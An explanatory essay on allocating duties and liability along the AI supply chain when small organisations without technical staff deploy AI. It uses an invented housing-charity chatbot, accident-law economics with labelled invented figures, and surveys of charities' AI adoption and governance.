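# Who should be responsible when organisations without technical staff deploy AI

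## Who builds, supplies and runs the tool

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. One company trains a general model, other companies turn that model into products, and schools, surgeries, shops and charities buy the products. Researchers call this an AI supply chain. A company that provides something another needs for its AI work is "upstream" of it, and the company that receives it is "downstream". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model companies and used more than 13,000 public documents to trace these links across a network of about 9,700 organisations. It describes a chain with resources and control concentrated at the top, while use and risk spread quickly at the bottom. The map is densest around the large companies because the search began there. A small organisation that signs up for a chatbot with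 a credit card would rarely leave a public record of it.

In an invented example, a housing and debt charity with nine staff, none of whom write software, wants to answer questions outside office hours. The office manager opens an account with a no-code chatbot builder (a service that lets customers assemble a chatbot by filling in forms), uploads the charity's advice leaflets, writes a greeting, and pastes a line of code into the charity's website. When a visitor types a question, the builder's software searches the leaflets and sends the relevant passages, the question and some standing instructions to a large language model that belongs to another company. The model's answer returns to the visitor through the builder's software.

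That third company is the *model developer*. It trains the model and controls its updates and its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model produces. The chatbot builder is the *platform*, the company that turns a model into a tool others can use. The charity is the *deployer*, because it uses the tool in its work and offers it to clients. It is also a *small deployer*, because nobody on its staff can test, modify or monitor an AI system beyond the settings provided. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions a similar real chain, in which universities buy exam-proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service.

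The labels for these roles vary between texts. The EU AI Act uses "provider" for whoever develops a system and markets it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the company in the middle of the supply chain and "user" for the organisation at the end, so "deployer" may mean the chatbot builder in one paper and the charity in another.

### The layers of the chatbot

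A visitor to the website sees one chatbot, but it has several layers, controlled by different parties. The table shows how this works in the charity's case. Products differ, especially in how much access customers get to the settings and logs.

| Layer | Who can see it | Who can change it | Who learns of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (the data and process that produce the model) | Model developer; everyone else sees what it publishes | Model developer | Model developer, from its own tests and from complaints |
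| Model updates | Model developer; platform in part, through version names and release notes | Model developer; platform can pick among the versions on offer | Model developer and platform; charity only if the answers visibly change |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Platform; charity sees the lines it wrote | Platform; charity can edit its own lines | Platform, if it tests |
| Uploaded documents | Charity and platform | Charity picks the files; platform controls how the software searches them | Charity, if someone compares answers with the files |
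| Settings | Charity sees the switches on its screen; platform sees the rest | The same division | Whoever tests next |
| Logs (records of conversations) | Platform; charity sees what its subscription includes | Platform decides what to record and for how long | Whoever reads them, which may be nobody |
| Placement before the public | Everyone | Charity | The client, then the charity's staff |

Suppose a tenant asks how long she has to answer an eviction claim. The chatbot gives 28 days, the correct figure is 14, and she misses the deadline. The charity may have uploaded a leaflet written before the rules changed. The platform's search may have retrieved a passage about a different kind of notice, or its standing instructions may push the model towards short, definite answers. Or the model developer may have introduced a new version last week that handles the passage differently. These faults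 look the same to the office manager, who can check only the leaflet.

A model update can change the chatbot without any action by the charity or the platform. The platform requests a model by name, and that name is often an alias that the model developer can reassign to a newer version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose about such changes. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, and five documented a way to stay on a fixed version, but only two published a central list of the version each alias currently referred to. One DeepSeek name stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model now in use is the one that underwent the published safety tests.

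One person did the scoring in that study, and a co-author audited the evidence. The study covers only public disclosure, and a large platform may well learn more through its own contract. The charity has no contract with the model developer, and the platform chooses the version for it. The gap is technically avoidable. Abraham and Bucknall point to Replicate, a hosting company that labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so anyone who noted the code can later check that nothing has changed.

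The system prompt is part of a hierarchy of instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, publicly described how the company wanted its models to behave. It set some rules that neither the companies building on those models nor their users could override. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on its API (the connection other companies' software uses to reach the model) and end users. In the charity's case, the operator is the platform. Neither hierarchy has a separate level for the platform's customer. Whatever the office manager types into the instructions box reaches the model as part of the platform's prompt, next to lines she has never seen. Those lines can also change quickly. Lawfare makes this point about the AI laboratories' own system prompts, and adds that Anthropic has published its prompts while other laboratories keep theirs private.

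Settings also depend on where the platform buys the model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently through the two services. The charity would have no reason to know which one its platform uses.

The logs may hold the only record of what the tenant asked and what answer she got. If the platform deletes conversations after thirty days and she complains after sixty, that record is gone. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites work that treats saved, time-stamped versions of a system as the most important accountability mechanism, because investigators can then examine the cause of a harm afterwards. The charity can keep dated copies of its leaflets but not of the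 model.

### What technical capacity consists of

Technical capacity is a set of separate abilities: choosing a tool, configuring it, testing it, monitoring it, repairing it and stopping it. An organisation, large or small, can have some of these abilities and lack others, as the charity does.

The charity can choose whether to use a chatbot and which one. The office manager could compare five chatbot builders, or decide that an answering machine would do. However, Cobbe and colleagues observe that customers must work out for themselves whether a problem calls for an AI service and which one suits it, and that they may lack the capacity to do so. The charity can also take the chatbot off its website within minutes by deleting one line of code, without help from any supplier. But somebody has to notice a fault first, and removing the chatbot from one website doesn't protect the platform's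 other customers.

Configuring the chatbot gives the charity only partial control over it. The charity chooses the leaflets, the greeting, its own instructions and any settings the platform provides. It could tell the chatbot to send every question about court deadlines to a telephone line, but it could not guarantee that the model would follow the instruction every time.

An organisation without technical staff can test the tool only to a limited extent. Staff at a housing charity, for example, can type in thirty questions to which they know the answers. This is worth doing, because the charity's advisers know the right answers better than anyone at the platform. Reed and colleagues note more generally that the organisation at the end of the chain best understands how it will use the tool, and hence what goes wrong if the tool fails. But thirty questions are a small sample, a model can answer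 the same question differently on another day, and the results apply only to the version tested. The charity cannot rely on independent testers either. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine model companies had terms that ban benchmarking outright or restrict competing uses in language broad enough to cover it.

The charity has very little capacity to monitor or repair the tool. A staff member could read transcripts when no client is waiting, if the subscription includes them. The charity can replace a leaflet or reword an instruction, but for anything deeper it has to write to the platform's support desk, which may in turn have to write to the model developer.

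Brown comes to a similar conclusion by comparing types of supply chain. A company that builds a system in-house has the most control, and presumably the staff to exercise it. A company that uses someone else's model through an API may understand the system in outline but lack the specialist expertise to monitor its risks or correct errors in the underlying model. Brown bases these categories on reasoning, without measurements, and they describe companies that connect to the model themselves. The charity is one step further from the model because it is a customer of such a company.

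### The problem of many hands

When several people helped to produce a harm, it can be hard to tell who should answer for it. Philosophers call this old difficulty the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied it to computing in 1996. When a mishap has many contributors, Nissenbaum wrote, "it may not be obvious who is to blame", because the event closest to the harm is often far from where someone made the decision. In the charity's case, the closest event is an answer on its website, and an engineer at the model developer who has never heard of the charity may have made the decision.

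*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, sets out the four levels of the original argument. Inside a software company, no single person makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts, often using code from elsewhere. Finished systems then depend on other systems, and hardware adds faults that are hard to distinguish from faults in the code. Machine learning involves more groups. One frames the task and gathers data, another trains the model, and another selects the version to release. Outsiders then adapt a general-purpose model to a narrow use its makers may never have considered. Cooper and colleagues argue that the makers may be partly to blame if they left the intended use vague.

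In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues argued that even this account was out of date. In the 1990s a vendor typically combined components into a finished product and handed it over. Now each company runs its component on its own machines and supplies it as a service, so it keeps control of the component after the sale. Suppliers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and small customers get standard contracts they can't negotiate. The dependence is unequal, since the supplier has many customers and can lose any one without much trouble.

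The same paper introduces the *accountability horizon*, the point in the chain beyond which a participant cannot see. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. The charity does not know how the developer trained the model, and the developer is unaware that tenants facing eviction are relying on it. A sound risk assessment needs knowledge of both the model and its use, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no participant has enough of both.

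Brown, writing for British policymakers in the same year, concluded that some firms that deal directly with customers, perhaps including small businesses, will lack the "power, access or capability" to deal with every risk. Brown therefore wanted suppliers to tell downstream customers when they update or retire a model, and customers to have a channel for reporting faults to whoever can fix them. The charity could use such a channel to report one tenant's missed deadline, and the platform could then act on the problem for all its customers.

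In later research that had Microsoft funding, Reed and colleagues give three reasons why information about risks is not passed on. Companies keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality. Some do not realise that they have created a risk. And some risks arise only when components from different companies work together, so no company could have found them by examining its own part. The wrong eviction deadline could have arisen this way, from a leaflet that was accurate but ambiguous, a search that returned half a paragraph, and a model that filled in the rest plausibly. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes the same pattern in recruitment software, where each party can claim to comply with the rules while the combined system discriminates.

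Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a chain of models as a technical challenge that people can meet. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *No One to Blame*. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they argue that in some arrangements nobody can answer for the outcome, and that no amount of effort will help unless the arrangement changes. Their test case was an open-source AI agent whose operator nobody could identify. The charity's chatbot is an easier case, because every link in the chain has an identifiable organisation that a court could summon. The remaining problem is that the organisation the tenant can find is not the one that could have prevented the error.

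### Duty, liability and moral responsibility

The question "Who is responsible?" can be about duty, liability or moral responsibility. A duty is something that law or ethics requires a party to do before any harm occurs, such as testing a chatbot or announcing an update. Liability is the obligation to pay for harm afterwards, and the law can impose it with or without fault. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. The 2011 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse it with liability.

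According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident that she could not have avoided by acting differently. By that standard, nobody should blame the office manager for an update she could neither see nor refuse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that recording a downstream organisation as the owner of a system does not by itself make it responsible for layers beyond its control. The charity still had some influence, because it decided to offer a chatbot to people facing eviction and could have excluded court deadlines from the topics the chatbot covered.

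A party can be liable for a harm without being to blame for it. Cooper and colleagues note that a society may hold a party accountable because it can afford to pay or is well placed to explain what happened, even if it did not directly cause the harm. The charity might have to compensate the tenant first and then seek *recourse*, meaning recovery of some or all of the money from the platform or the model developer. Duties can be divided differently from liability, with the developer announcing updates, the platform testing them and the charity keeping its leaflets current. The tenant knows only the charity, whose name is on the website, even though the charity can do the least about the tool's errors.

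## How to decide who should carry a duty

Economists and lawyers who study accidents have long worked on cases like the tenant's, where several parties could have reduced a risk and the law has to choose which of them must act. They compare what each precaution would cost each party. Moral philosophers also ask what each party can do, who gains from the activity, and who chose to take part in it.

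### The cheapest precaution

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. This party, the *least-cost avoider*, may be the injurer, the victim or a third person. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that if people could bargain in advance at no cost, they would arrange for the least-cost avoider to take care, regardless of who was legally liable. In practice, bargaining costs too much. A tenant can't negotiate with a model developer before typing a question, so a court or legislature has to choose the party they would have agreed on.

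The rule works well only when one party can prevent the whole accident alone, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of the subject. Chatbot errors rarely meet that condition. Testing by the platform won't update the charity's old leaflet, and a correct leaflet doesn't help if the model misreads it.

Shavell's own model allows for several parties, each taking more or less care. Let *x* be the money or effort that a party spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the size of the harm in money. The probability falls as *x* rises, though each extra pound buys a smaller reduction. The expected harm is *p(x)h*, and the total cost to society is:

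*x + p(x)h*

The best level of care, *x\**, makes this sum as small as possible. Below it, a little more care would save more than it costs, and above it the extra care costs more than it saves. Some accidents remain even at the best level. When the platform spends *x₁* on care and the charity spends *x₂*, and both affect the probability, the sum to minimise becomes:

*x₁ + x₂ + p(x₁, x₂)h*

Including the model developer would add an *x₃*. The formula gives a pound spent by a nine-person charity the same weight as a pound spent by a technology company, so it can identify the cheapest arrangement but not the fairest.

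### Two precautions with invented prices

Suppose that 4,000 small charities use the same chatbot builder. All the figures here are invented.

One possible precaution is to test how the chatbot handles court deadlines. The test would cut the annual chance that a wrong answer makes a charity's client miss a deadline from 2% to 0.5%. A missed deadline costs £30,000, so the test reduces expected harm by £450 per charity, from £600 to £150. A charity would have to pay a consultant £1,500 to run it, while the platform could run it once for all 4,000 of its customers for £20,000, or £5 per charity. If every charity bought its own test, together they would spend £6 million on nearly the same work.

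The other precaution is to check the local telephone numbers the chatbot gives out, such as the night shelter's and the council homelessness team's. Without checks, there is a 5% chance per year at each charity that a dead number leads to £10,000 of harm. Regular checks reduce that chance to 1%, which cuts the expected harm by £400 a year. The charity's staff already know these services and could call them all for £160 of staff time. The platform would have to research services in hundreds of towns, at £500 per charity.

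| Arrangement (per charity, per year) | Cost of care | Expected harm remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes either precaution | £0 | £1,100 | £1,100 |
| Each charity takes both | £1,660 | £250 | £1,910 |
| The platform takes both | £505 | £250 | £755 |
| The platform tests, each charity checks its numbers | £165 | £250 | £415 |

The cheapest arrangement splits the work by task. Making the charities do everything costs more than doing nothing, and they would probably not comply, because a charity that skips the test saves £1,500 and faces £600 in expected damages. Schäfer and Schönenberger note that a party will ignore a legal standard if meeting it costs more than taking a sensible level of care and paying for any remaining accidents.

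The platform's advantage in testing doesn't depend on the exact numbers used here, because it comes from spreading a fixed cost across customers. With only 14 customers the platform is already the cheaper tester, and with 45 the test prevents more harm than it costs. Even if the model developer changed the model ten times in a year and the platform repeated the test each time, the cost would be £50 per charity. The charity's advantage with telephone numbers comes from local knowledge, which the platform doesn't gain by adding customers.

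The same reasoning applies to dividing the work of testing. The platform can test the model, the search software and the standing instructions, which all its customers share. It can't tell whether one charity's leaflet is out of date, although it could easily ask every customer to enter an expiry date for each document. The reasoning also applies to sharing information, since a company that has found a fault can tell others about it with very little effort, while a small deployer might be unable to discover it however much it spent.

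### Standards of care and fixed shares

When several parties can take care, dividing the damages between them in fixed proportions works badly. Suppose that the charity and the platform each pay half of any damages, whatever they did beforehand. Reading a sample of transcripts every week would cost the charity £250 a year and prevent £400 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the charity would save only £200 in damages, so it would leave the transcripts unread. Shavell shows that the problem is general when parties decide separately. Each takes the right amount of care only if it faces the whole loss, and they can't all face the whole loss when their shares add up to it.

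A negligence rule can give every party a reason to take care. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less than *due care*, the standard set by the court. If the platform has met its standard and the charity has not, the charity pays for the entire loss, so it has a reason to read the transcripts. The same holds for any party that falls short while the others comply. Shavell shows that full compliance is then the only stable outcome, provided that the court sets the standards correctly. For the chatbot, this favours giving each party a definite list of duties rather than a percentage of the loss.

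However, it is hard to set the standards correctly. The court has to know how much each precaution costs and how far it reduces the risk, and then find out what the party actually did. It can't include care in the standard that it can't observe. A judge could easily establish whether the charity rang the shelter, but would find it much harder to judge whether a model developer ran the right tests before an update. Under *strict liability*, where a party pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was at fault, the judge wouldn't need to assess the testing. Because the developer would have to pay either way, it would have its own reasons to find the right amount of testing.

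Strict liability also makes a party consider whether to offer a service at all. In an example from Schäfer and Schönenberger, an activity is worth 100 to the person doing it, proper precautions cost 80, and accidents still cause 30 in harm. Under a negligence rule, that person takes the precautions, owes nothing for the accidents and keeps 20, while society loses 10. A platform that signs up debt advisers, clinics and crisis lines could likewise take every proper precaution and still sell to some customers who would be better off without the product.

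### When the liable party cannot pay

Liability influences only a party that has something to lose. A party is *judgment-proof* when its assets, *A*, are smaller than the harm it causes, *h*. It cannot lose more than *A*, so under strict liability it minimises *x + p(x)A* and spends too little on care.

Suppose one outdated leaflet misleads 20 tenants before anyone notices, and each loses £30,000. The total harm is £600,000, and the charity's reserves are £40,000. Paying a housing lawyer £500 a year to review the leaflets would cut the chance of this from 1% to 0.2%. The review prevents £4,800 of expected harm but reduces the charity's own expected loss by only £320. A charity concerned only with its own money would skip the review. If the worst then happened, each tenant would receive at most £2,000.

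The injurers in Shavell's model care only about their own money. Charities usually care about more than that, and a manager who has met the tenants may well pay for the review, so the model probably overestimates how careless a charity would be. It doesn't overestimate the shortage of compensation, because caring about tenants doesn't increase the reserves a charity can pay from.

The evidence that organisations behave differently when they have few assets comes from other fields. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that empirical studies of environmental liability found strong signs of this effect, and that it can also apply to large firms when the possible harm is large enough. Moving the duty up the supply chain does not always reach a party that can pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a typical case, because early-stage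 companies with little money can serve thousands of users, and one systematic error could cost far more than the company owns. The charity's platform could be run by such a company. If it gave the same wrong deadline to one tenant at each of 400 charities, the bill would be £12 million.

The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a party that meets the negligence standard owes nothing. If the charity had reserves of £60,000, the review would cut its expected liability by £480 under strict liability, slightly less than the review's £500 cost, so it would skip the review. Under negligence, the review would cut its expected liability from £600 to nothing, so it would carry out the review. With reserves of £40,000, it would skip the review under either rule.

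One remedy Shavell discusses is *vicarious liability*, which makes a second party answer for harm that the first one causes, as when a large contractor pays for the accidents of a small subcontractor. It makes sense if the second party has more money, knows more about the risk, or both, and can influence what the first party does. A well-funded platform would often meet these conditions. A law could also bar organisations with few assets from the activity, but Shavell calls this a blunt instrument, since it excludes some whose work does more good than harm. Such a law would exclude most small charities. Shavell also discusses compulsory insurance and direct regulation. Regulation sets out precautions in advance, so it doesn't depend on what a party could pay after an accident, but the regulator needs to know which precautions are worth requiring.

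### When someone else always pays

Making the platform or the model developer pay for all harm would solve the problem of the charity having too few assets to pay, but it would weaken the charity's incentive to take care. In Shavell's model, a victim who always receives full compensation takes no care, because an accident costs her nothing. The same incentive would apply to the charity, as it does to any party whose mistakes someone else pays for. If the platform had to cover the harm from dead telephone numbers, the charity would save nothing by spending £160 on checks, and £400 of avoidable harm would remain.

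The traditional correction is a defence of *contributory negligence*, under which the injurer pays in full unless the victim failed to take due care. In the basic model, this gives both sides the right incentives. But if the rule were applied unchanged to the chatbot, a tenant would lose her compensation because the charity had neglected its telephone list. A better version would have the platform pay the tenant, then recover the money from the charity if the charity had skipped its own checks. The charity would then bear the loss, but only up to the limit of its reserves.

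No liability rule is perfect, because parties choose how much to do as well as how careful to be. They decide, for example, how many charities to sign up or how many subjects to let the chatbot cover. Each party would choose the right amount of activity only if it bore the full accident losses, and they can't all do so. Shavell proves this for injurers and victims, and concludes that the choice of rule depends on whose level of activity matters more.

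### Rules aimed only at the downstream party

Lawmakers often prefer to regulate how a technology is used rather than the technology itself. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can reduce safety. It models a game between a *generalist*, which builds a general-purpose model, and a *specialist*, which adapts it to one field. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies, which then bargain over how to share the revenue. The generalist then decides how much to invest in safety, and the specialist sees the result and decides how much to add. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing. Revenue rises with the safety of the final product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

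In the simplest version, safety is a single number and all the cost and revenue constants equal 1. If the companies share revenue equally and nobody regulates them, each adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. If a regulator instead requires the specialist alone to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the companies achieved without regulation, the generalist can stop investing. The specialist must then supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market, and staying is still barely profitable. Safety drops to 0.49, the generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005.

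With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 makes the product about a quarter less safe than it would be with no rule. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't lower safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak rule aimed only at the specialist will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both receive some. They also solved 49,686 versions of a richer game, in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found that rules can backfire there too.

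Regulating both companies works much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The companies couldn't have reached this result through a promise that wasn't legally binding, because the specialist would have gained by cutting back once the generalist had invested.

The specialist in this model resembles the platform more than the charity, because it has engineers, earns revenue and can make what it receives safer. The model also assumes that enforcement is perfect and that customers will pay more for a safer product. The second assumption is doubtful where customers can't tell how safe a chatbot is. The model's exact figures therefore don't apply to small deployers, but a company still has less reason to invest in safety if the law obliges its customer to make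 up the shortfall. The charity couldn't make it up, so it would withdraw the chatbot or, more probably, break the rule without knowing it.

### Ability, benefit and choice

According to the principle that *ought implies can*, usually traced to Immanuel Kant, nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. This rules out some duties for the charity, such as guaranteeing the accuracy of a model whose weights it has never had access to. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes that liability for a failure in one layer of an AI system can go to whoever controls that layer.

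The principle doesn't always settle who should carry a duty, because inability is often a lack of money. The charity could buy the £1,500 test if it closed its advice desk for a week. Most people would call that an unreasonable demand, but to explain why, they would have to compare the cost of the test with the good it does, as the economists do. The principle also doesn't place a duty on anyone else, and the model developer can't check the charity's leaflets either.

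Another moral argument is that those who benefit should bear some of the harm. This seems fair for the model developer and the platform, which earn money from each additional customer. The charity and its clients also benefit, or the charity would have no reason to offer the chatbot. Benefiting is a good reason to make someone pay, but it is a poor guide to who should do which task, because a company can profit from the chatbot without knowing the shelter's telephone number.

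The main reply on behalf of the companies is that an organisation chooses to adopt a tool it can't assess. Someone who has never learned to drive can't excuse a crash by saying she couldn't steer, because she could have stayed out of the car. The charity could likewise have declined the chatbot. Shavell's analysis supports a version of this reply. Where taking care is unusually expensive for some people, a court may do well to hold them to a stricter standard than their own costs would justify, because the most dangerous of them will then give up the activity rather than pay to meet the standard.

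Whether a charity should give up its chatbot depends on what the chatbot is worth and what the companies upstream have done. Suppose out-of-hours answers are worth £700 a year to each charity and its clients, after paying for the subscription. If the platform runs its test and the charity checks its numbers, care and remaining harm cost £415 in total, so the service is worthwhile. If the platform doesn't test, the total rises to £860 and the charity should switch the chatbot off. A charity that can't find out whether the platform has tested can't tell whether to keep the chatbot. The argument from choice is therefore fair only to the extent that the companies upstream disclose what they have done. It is weaker still when an AI feature arrives in an update to software the charity already uses, because the charity may never have decided to adopt it.

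Small deployers choose whether to adopt a tool, and that choice justifies giving them some duties. For example, they can ask the supplier beforehand whether it has tested the tool on the subjects they want it to cover, which doesn't require an engineer.

### What experts and industry bodies recommend

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries who should address 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see the group's answers, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The experts rated seven types of actor on a five-point scale from "not at all responsible" to "primarily responsible".

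The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most risks. Affected members of the public mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts judged them and AI users to be the most vulnerable. Deployers fell in between, with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. One participant compared upstream AI companies with social media platforms, calling them "the best point of intervention".

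The study gives clear evidence that specialists look first to developers, but it doesn't show how to divide duties for a charity's chatbot. Its definition of responsibility combines who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm, so a high rating for developers could reflect any of the three. The 24 risks include weapons, cyberattacks and the concentration of power, where a small charity has nothing to contribute, and the study groups deployers that have engineers with those that don't. The experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely a matter of values, which more data wouldn't resolve. They didn't ask which precautions work or what those precautions cost, and the economic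 argument depends on both.

Two industry bodies with an interest in the outcome have published answers. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, wants each company's responsibilities to fit its role as developer, integrator (BSA's word for the platform) or deployer. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* compares this with privacy law, which distinguishes organisations that decide how to use personal data from those that process it on their behalf. In principle, this is the same split by task that the least-cost argument supports.

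The details of BSA's document favour BSA's members, because each task it lists for the deployer is one that a software company doesn't have to perform. It describes the deployer as generally best placed to check that a tool's use matches its intended use, build in human oversight, review outputs, receive complaints and assess conditions that affect performance. Its example of a deployer is a bank making loan decisions. A bank can employ people to do all this. The housing charity can receive complaints and knows how it uses the chatbot, but it can't review answers that the chatbot gives at two in the morning before the tenant reads them. BSA is right that the deployer knows most about the use, but not every deployer can act on what it knows.

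The App Association represents small technology companies, whose position is closer to the platform's than to the charity's. Its *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* (2024) would give appropriate responsibilities to those with the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk. It also recommends basing requirements for small businesses that develop or use AI on "demonstrated harms". This would protect small deployers from paperwork about speculative risks, but it relies on someone recording the harms, and a tenant who misses a deadline may never learn that the chatbot was wrong. The association recommended the framework again in 2025, as a way to promote responsible innovation without limiting small businesses' ability to compete.

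### The effect on prices and access

The most practical objection to upstream liability is that small organisations would pay for it or lose the tools. In Shavell's model they would pay for it, because a firm in a competitive market adds its expected liability to its price. In the chatbot example, a platform that tests properly and is liable for the remaining wrong deadlines would have to charge each charity another £155 a year, £5 for the test and £150 for the harm the test doesn't prevent. This would raise a £300 subscription by about half.

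The charity and its clients would benefit, because they were bearing £600 of expected harm before. But most of the gain would go to tenants, while the charity pays the bill. A charity that underestimates the risk will think the cheaper, unprotected subscription is the better offer. Shavell similarly concludes that buyers decline warranties when they think a product is safer than it is. Leaving the choice to customers therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Competition wouldn't solve it either, because if customers can't tell a careful supplier from a careless one, a supplier can't charge more for taking care and, without liability, has no financial reason to take any.

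Losing access altogether is a more serious danger. Schäfer and Schönenberger report that expanding product liability drove insurance premiums so high that many manufacturers left their markets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns that liability alone can lead to too much caution when a technology is new and its risks are uncertain. A platform that can't estimate how often its chatbot misstates a deadline might ban housing advice in its terms. That is the right result if the service does more harm than good, but if the platform has just never measured the risk, tenants lose a useful service for no good reason.

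What the platform must charge depends on which harms it is liable for. If it were also liable for dead telephone numbers, the charities would have no financial reason to check them, and the extra charge would rise from £155 to £655 for careful and careless charities alike. Limiting the platform's liability to the tasks it can do cheaply keeps the charge down and leaves each charity a financial reason to ring the shelter and check its number.

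## What small organisations can and cannot do

The division of work in the chatbot example assumes that the charity would ring the night shelter to check the number, but couldn't sensibly run the deadline test itself. Surveys of charities, congregations and hospitals give some idea of whether assumptions like these hold. One weakness of the charity and church surveys is that most of them collected answers from whoever chose to fill in an online form. Their questions also covered AI use, worries and written policies far more often than tasks such as checking answers or reading transcripts.

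### Charities

The consultants Zoe Amar and Nissa Ramsay run the Charity Digital Skills Report, an annual British survey. The 2026 edition had 807 responses, 71% of them from charities with incomes of up to £1 million. According to Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026), 79% of the organisations routinely use AI, up from 76% a year earlier. BHP's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the findings, gives a figure of 92% for larger charities, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the small ones routinely use it.

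Small and large charities differ more in how they govern AI than in whether they use it. Charity Times' *‘Squeezed organisational finances’ biggest barrier to charities’ digital progress* reports that almost four in five large charities have an AI policy or are developing one, compared with just over a third of small charities. Civil Society puts the figure for small charities at 36% and says they all have a policy, but if Charity Times' wording is right, some are still developing one. Among charities of all sizes, 44% take no action to manage AI risks.

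Trustees, the volunteers who are legally responsible for a charity, can rarely make up for a lack of technical staff. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, reports that 46% of charities have no trustee with relevant digital expertise. The figure for small charities is 49%, so a higher income doesn't reliably mean a better-informed board. Respondents rated a third of boards as having poor AI skills, and only 12% said their board had a strong grasp of AI. Day-to-day IT support depends much more on size. Three in ten small charities told Amar and Ramsay that their IT support and hardware were poor or non-existent, compared with one in ten large ones.

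The results of such a survey depend heavily on who has replied so far. When Amar and Ramsay had 240 responses, Charity Times' *Gap in AI use between large and small charities 'has now closed'* reported that almost nine in ten charities used AI every day and that size made little difference. By the time 807 had replied, overall use was down to 79% and the gap between large and small charities had reappeared, perhaps because the keenest users answered first.

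Canada has better figures by organisation size. Lasby and Baker (2026) surveyed 963 organisations online between June and September 2025 for *The State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Canadian Nonprofits*, a report for Imagine Canada, a national body for charities. They weighted the responses by size, region and field of work to make the results resemble the sector as a whole.

| Paid staff | Use AI | Have an AI policy | Are developing one |
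|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 8% | 11% |
| 1 to 4 | 82% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 to 9 | 84% | 4% | 22% |
| 10 to 24 | 88% | 11% | 30% |
| 25 to 99 | 92% | 12% | 35% |
| 100 or more | 99% | 45% | 29% |

The clear break comes at 100 staff, and the differences between the smallest groups are probably too slight to mean anything. An organisation with nine employees, like the housing charity, very likely uses AI and very likely has no written rules for it. Outside help is rare too. Only 9% of all organisations had used a consultant for AI work, and 16% had used a network of any kind. Among those with annual revenues below C$2 million, 12% had used a network, compared with 43% of those with C$10 million or more.

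Lasby and Baker found that 80% of organisations use AI, but they treat this figure as the upper end of the plausible range. They counted an organisation as a user if anyone in it used AI for even one of 16 listed tasks, and a list reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget. Organisations without AI were also less likely to reply. In the same year, Statistics Canada asked a narrower question and found that 12% of businesses, including nonprofits, used AI to produce goods or deliver services. Some of Lasby and Baker's respondents came through an email to Microsoft Canada's nonprofit customers, and Microsoft's philanthropic arm was a partner in the project. Weighting responses by organisation size can't correct for having too many respondents who are interested in AI.

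A larger share of respondents reported written rules in a 2026 survey by NTEN, a membership network for nonprofit technology, and the consultancy Bridgespan. Wong, Brine and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Your AI Path*, report that 38% of organisations had written guidance on safe and responsible AI use, while 57% had yet to name a group responsible for overseeing AI. The survey drew 917 leaders and staff from several countries, but they could skip questions, and only 403 answered the one about written guidance. The invitation, NTEN and Bridgespan's *2026 State of Nonprofit AI Adoption and Governance*, was open to anyone working in a nonprofit or foundation and asked others to forward it to people they knew. "Written guidance" is also broader than the formal policies that Lasby and Baker counted. For these reasons, the gap between 38% and Canada's 10% doesn't show that American nonprofits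 are four times as well prepared.

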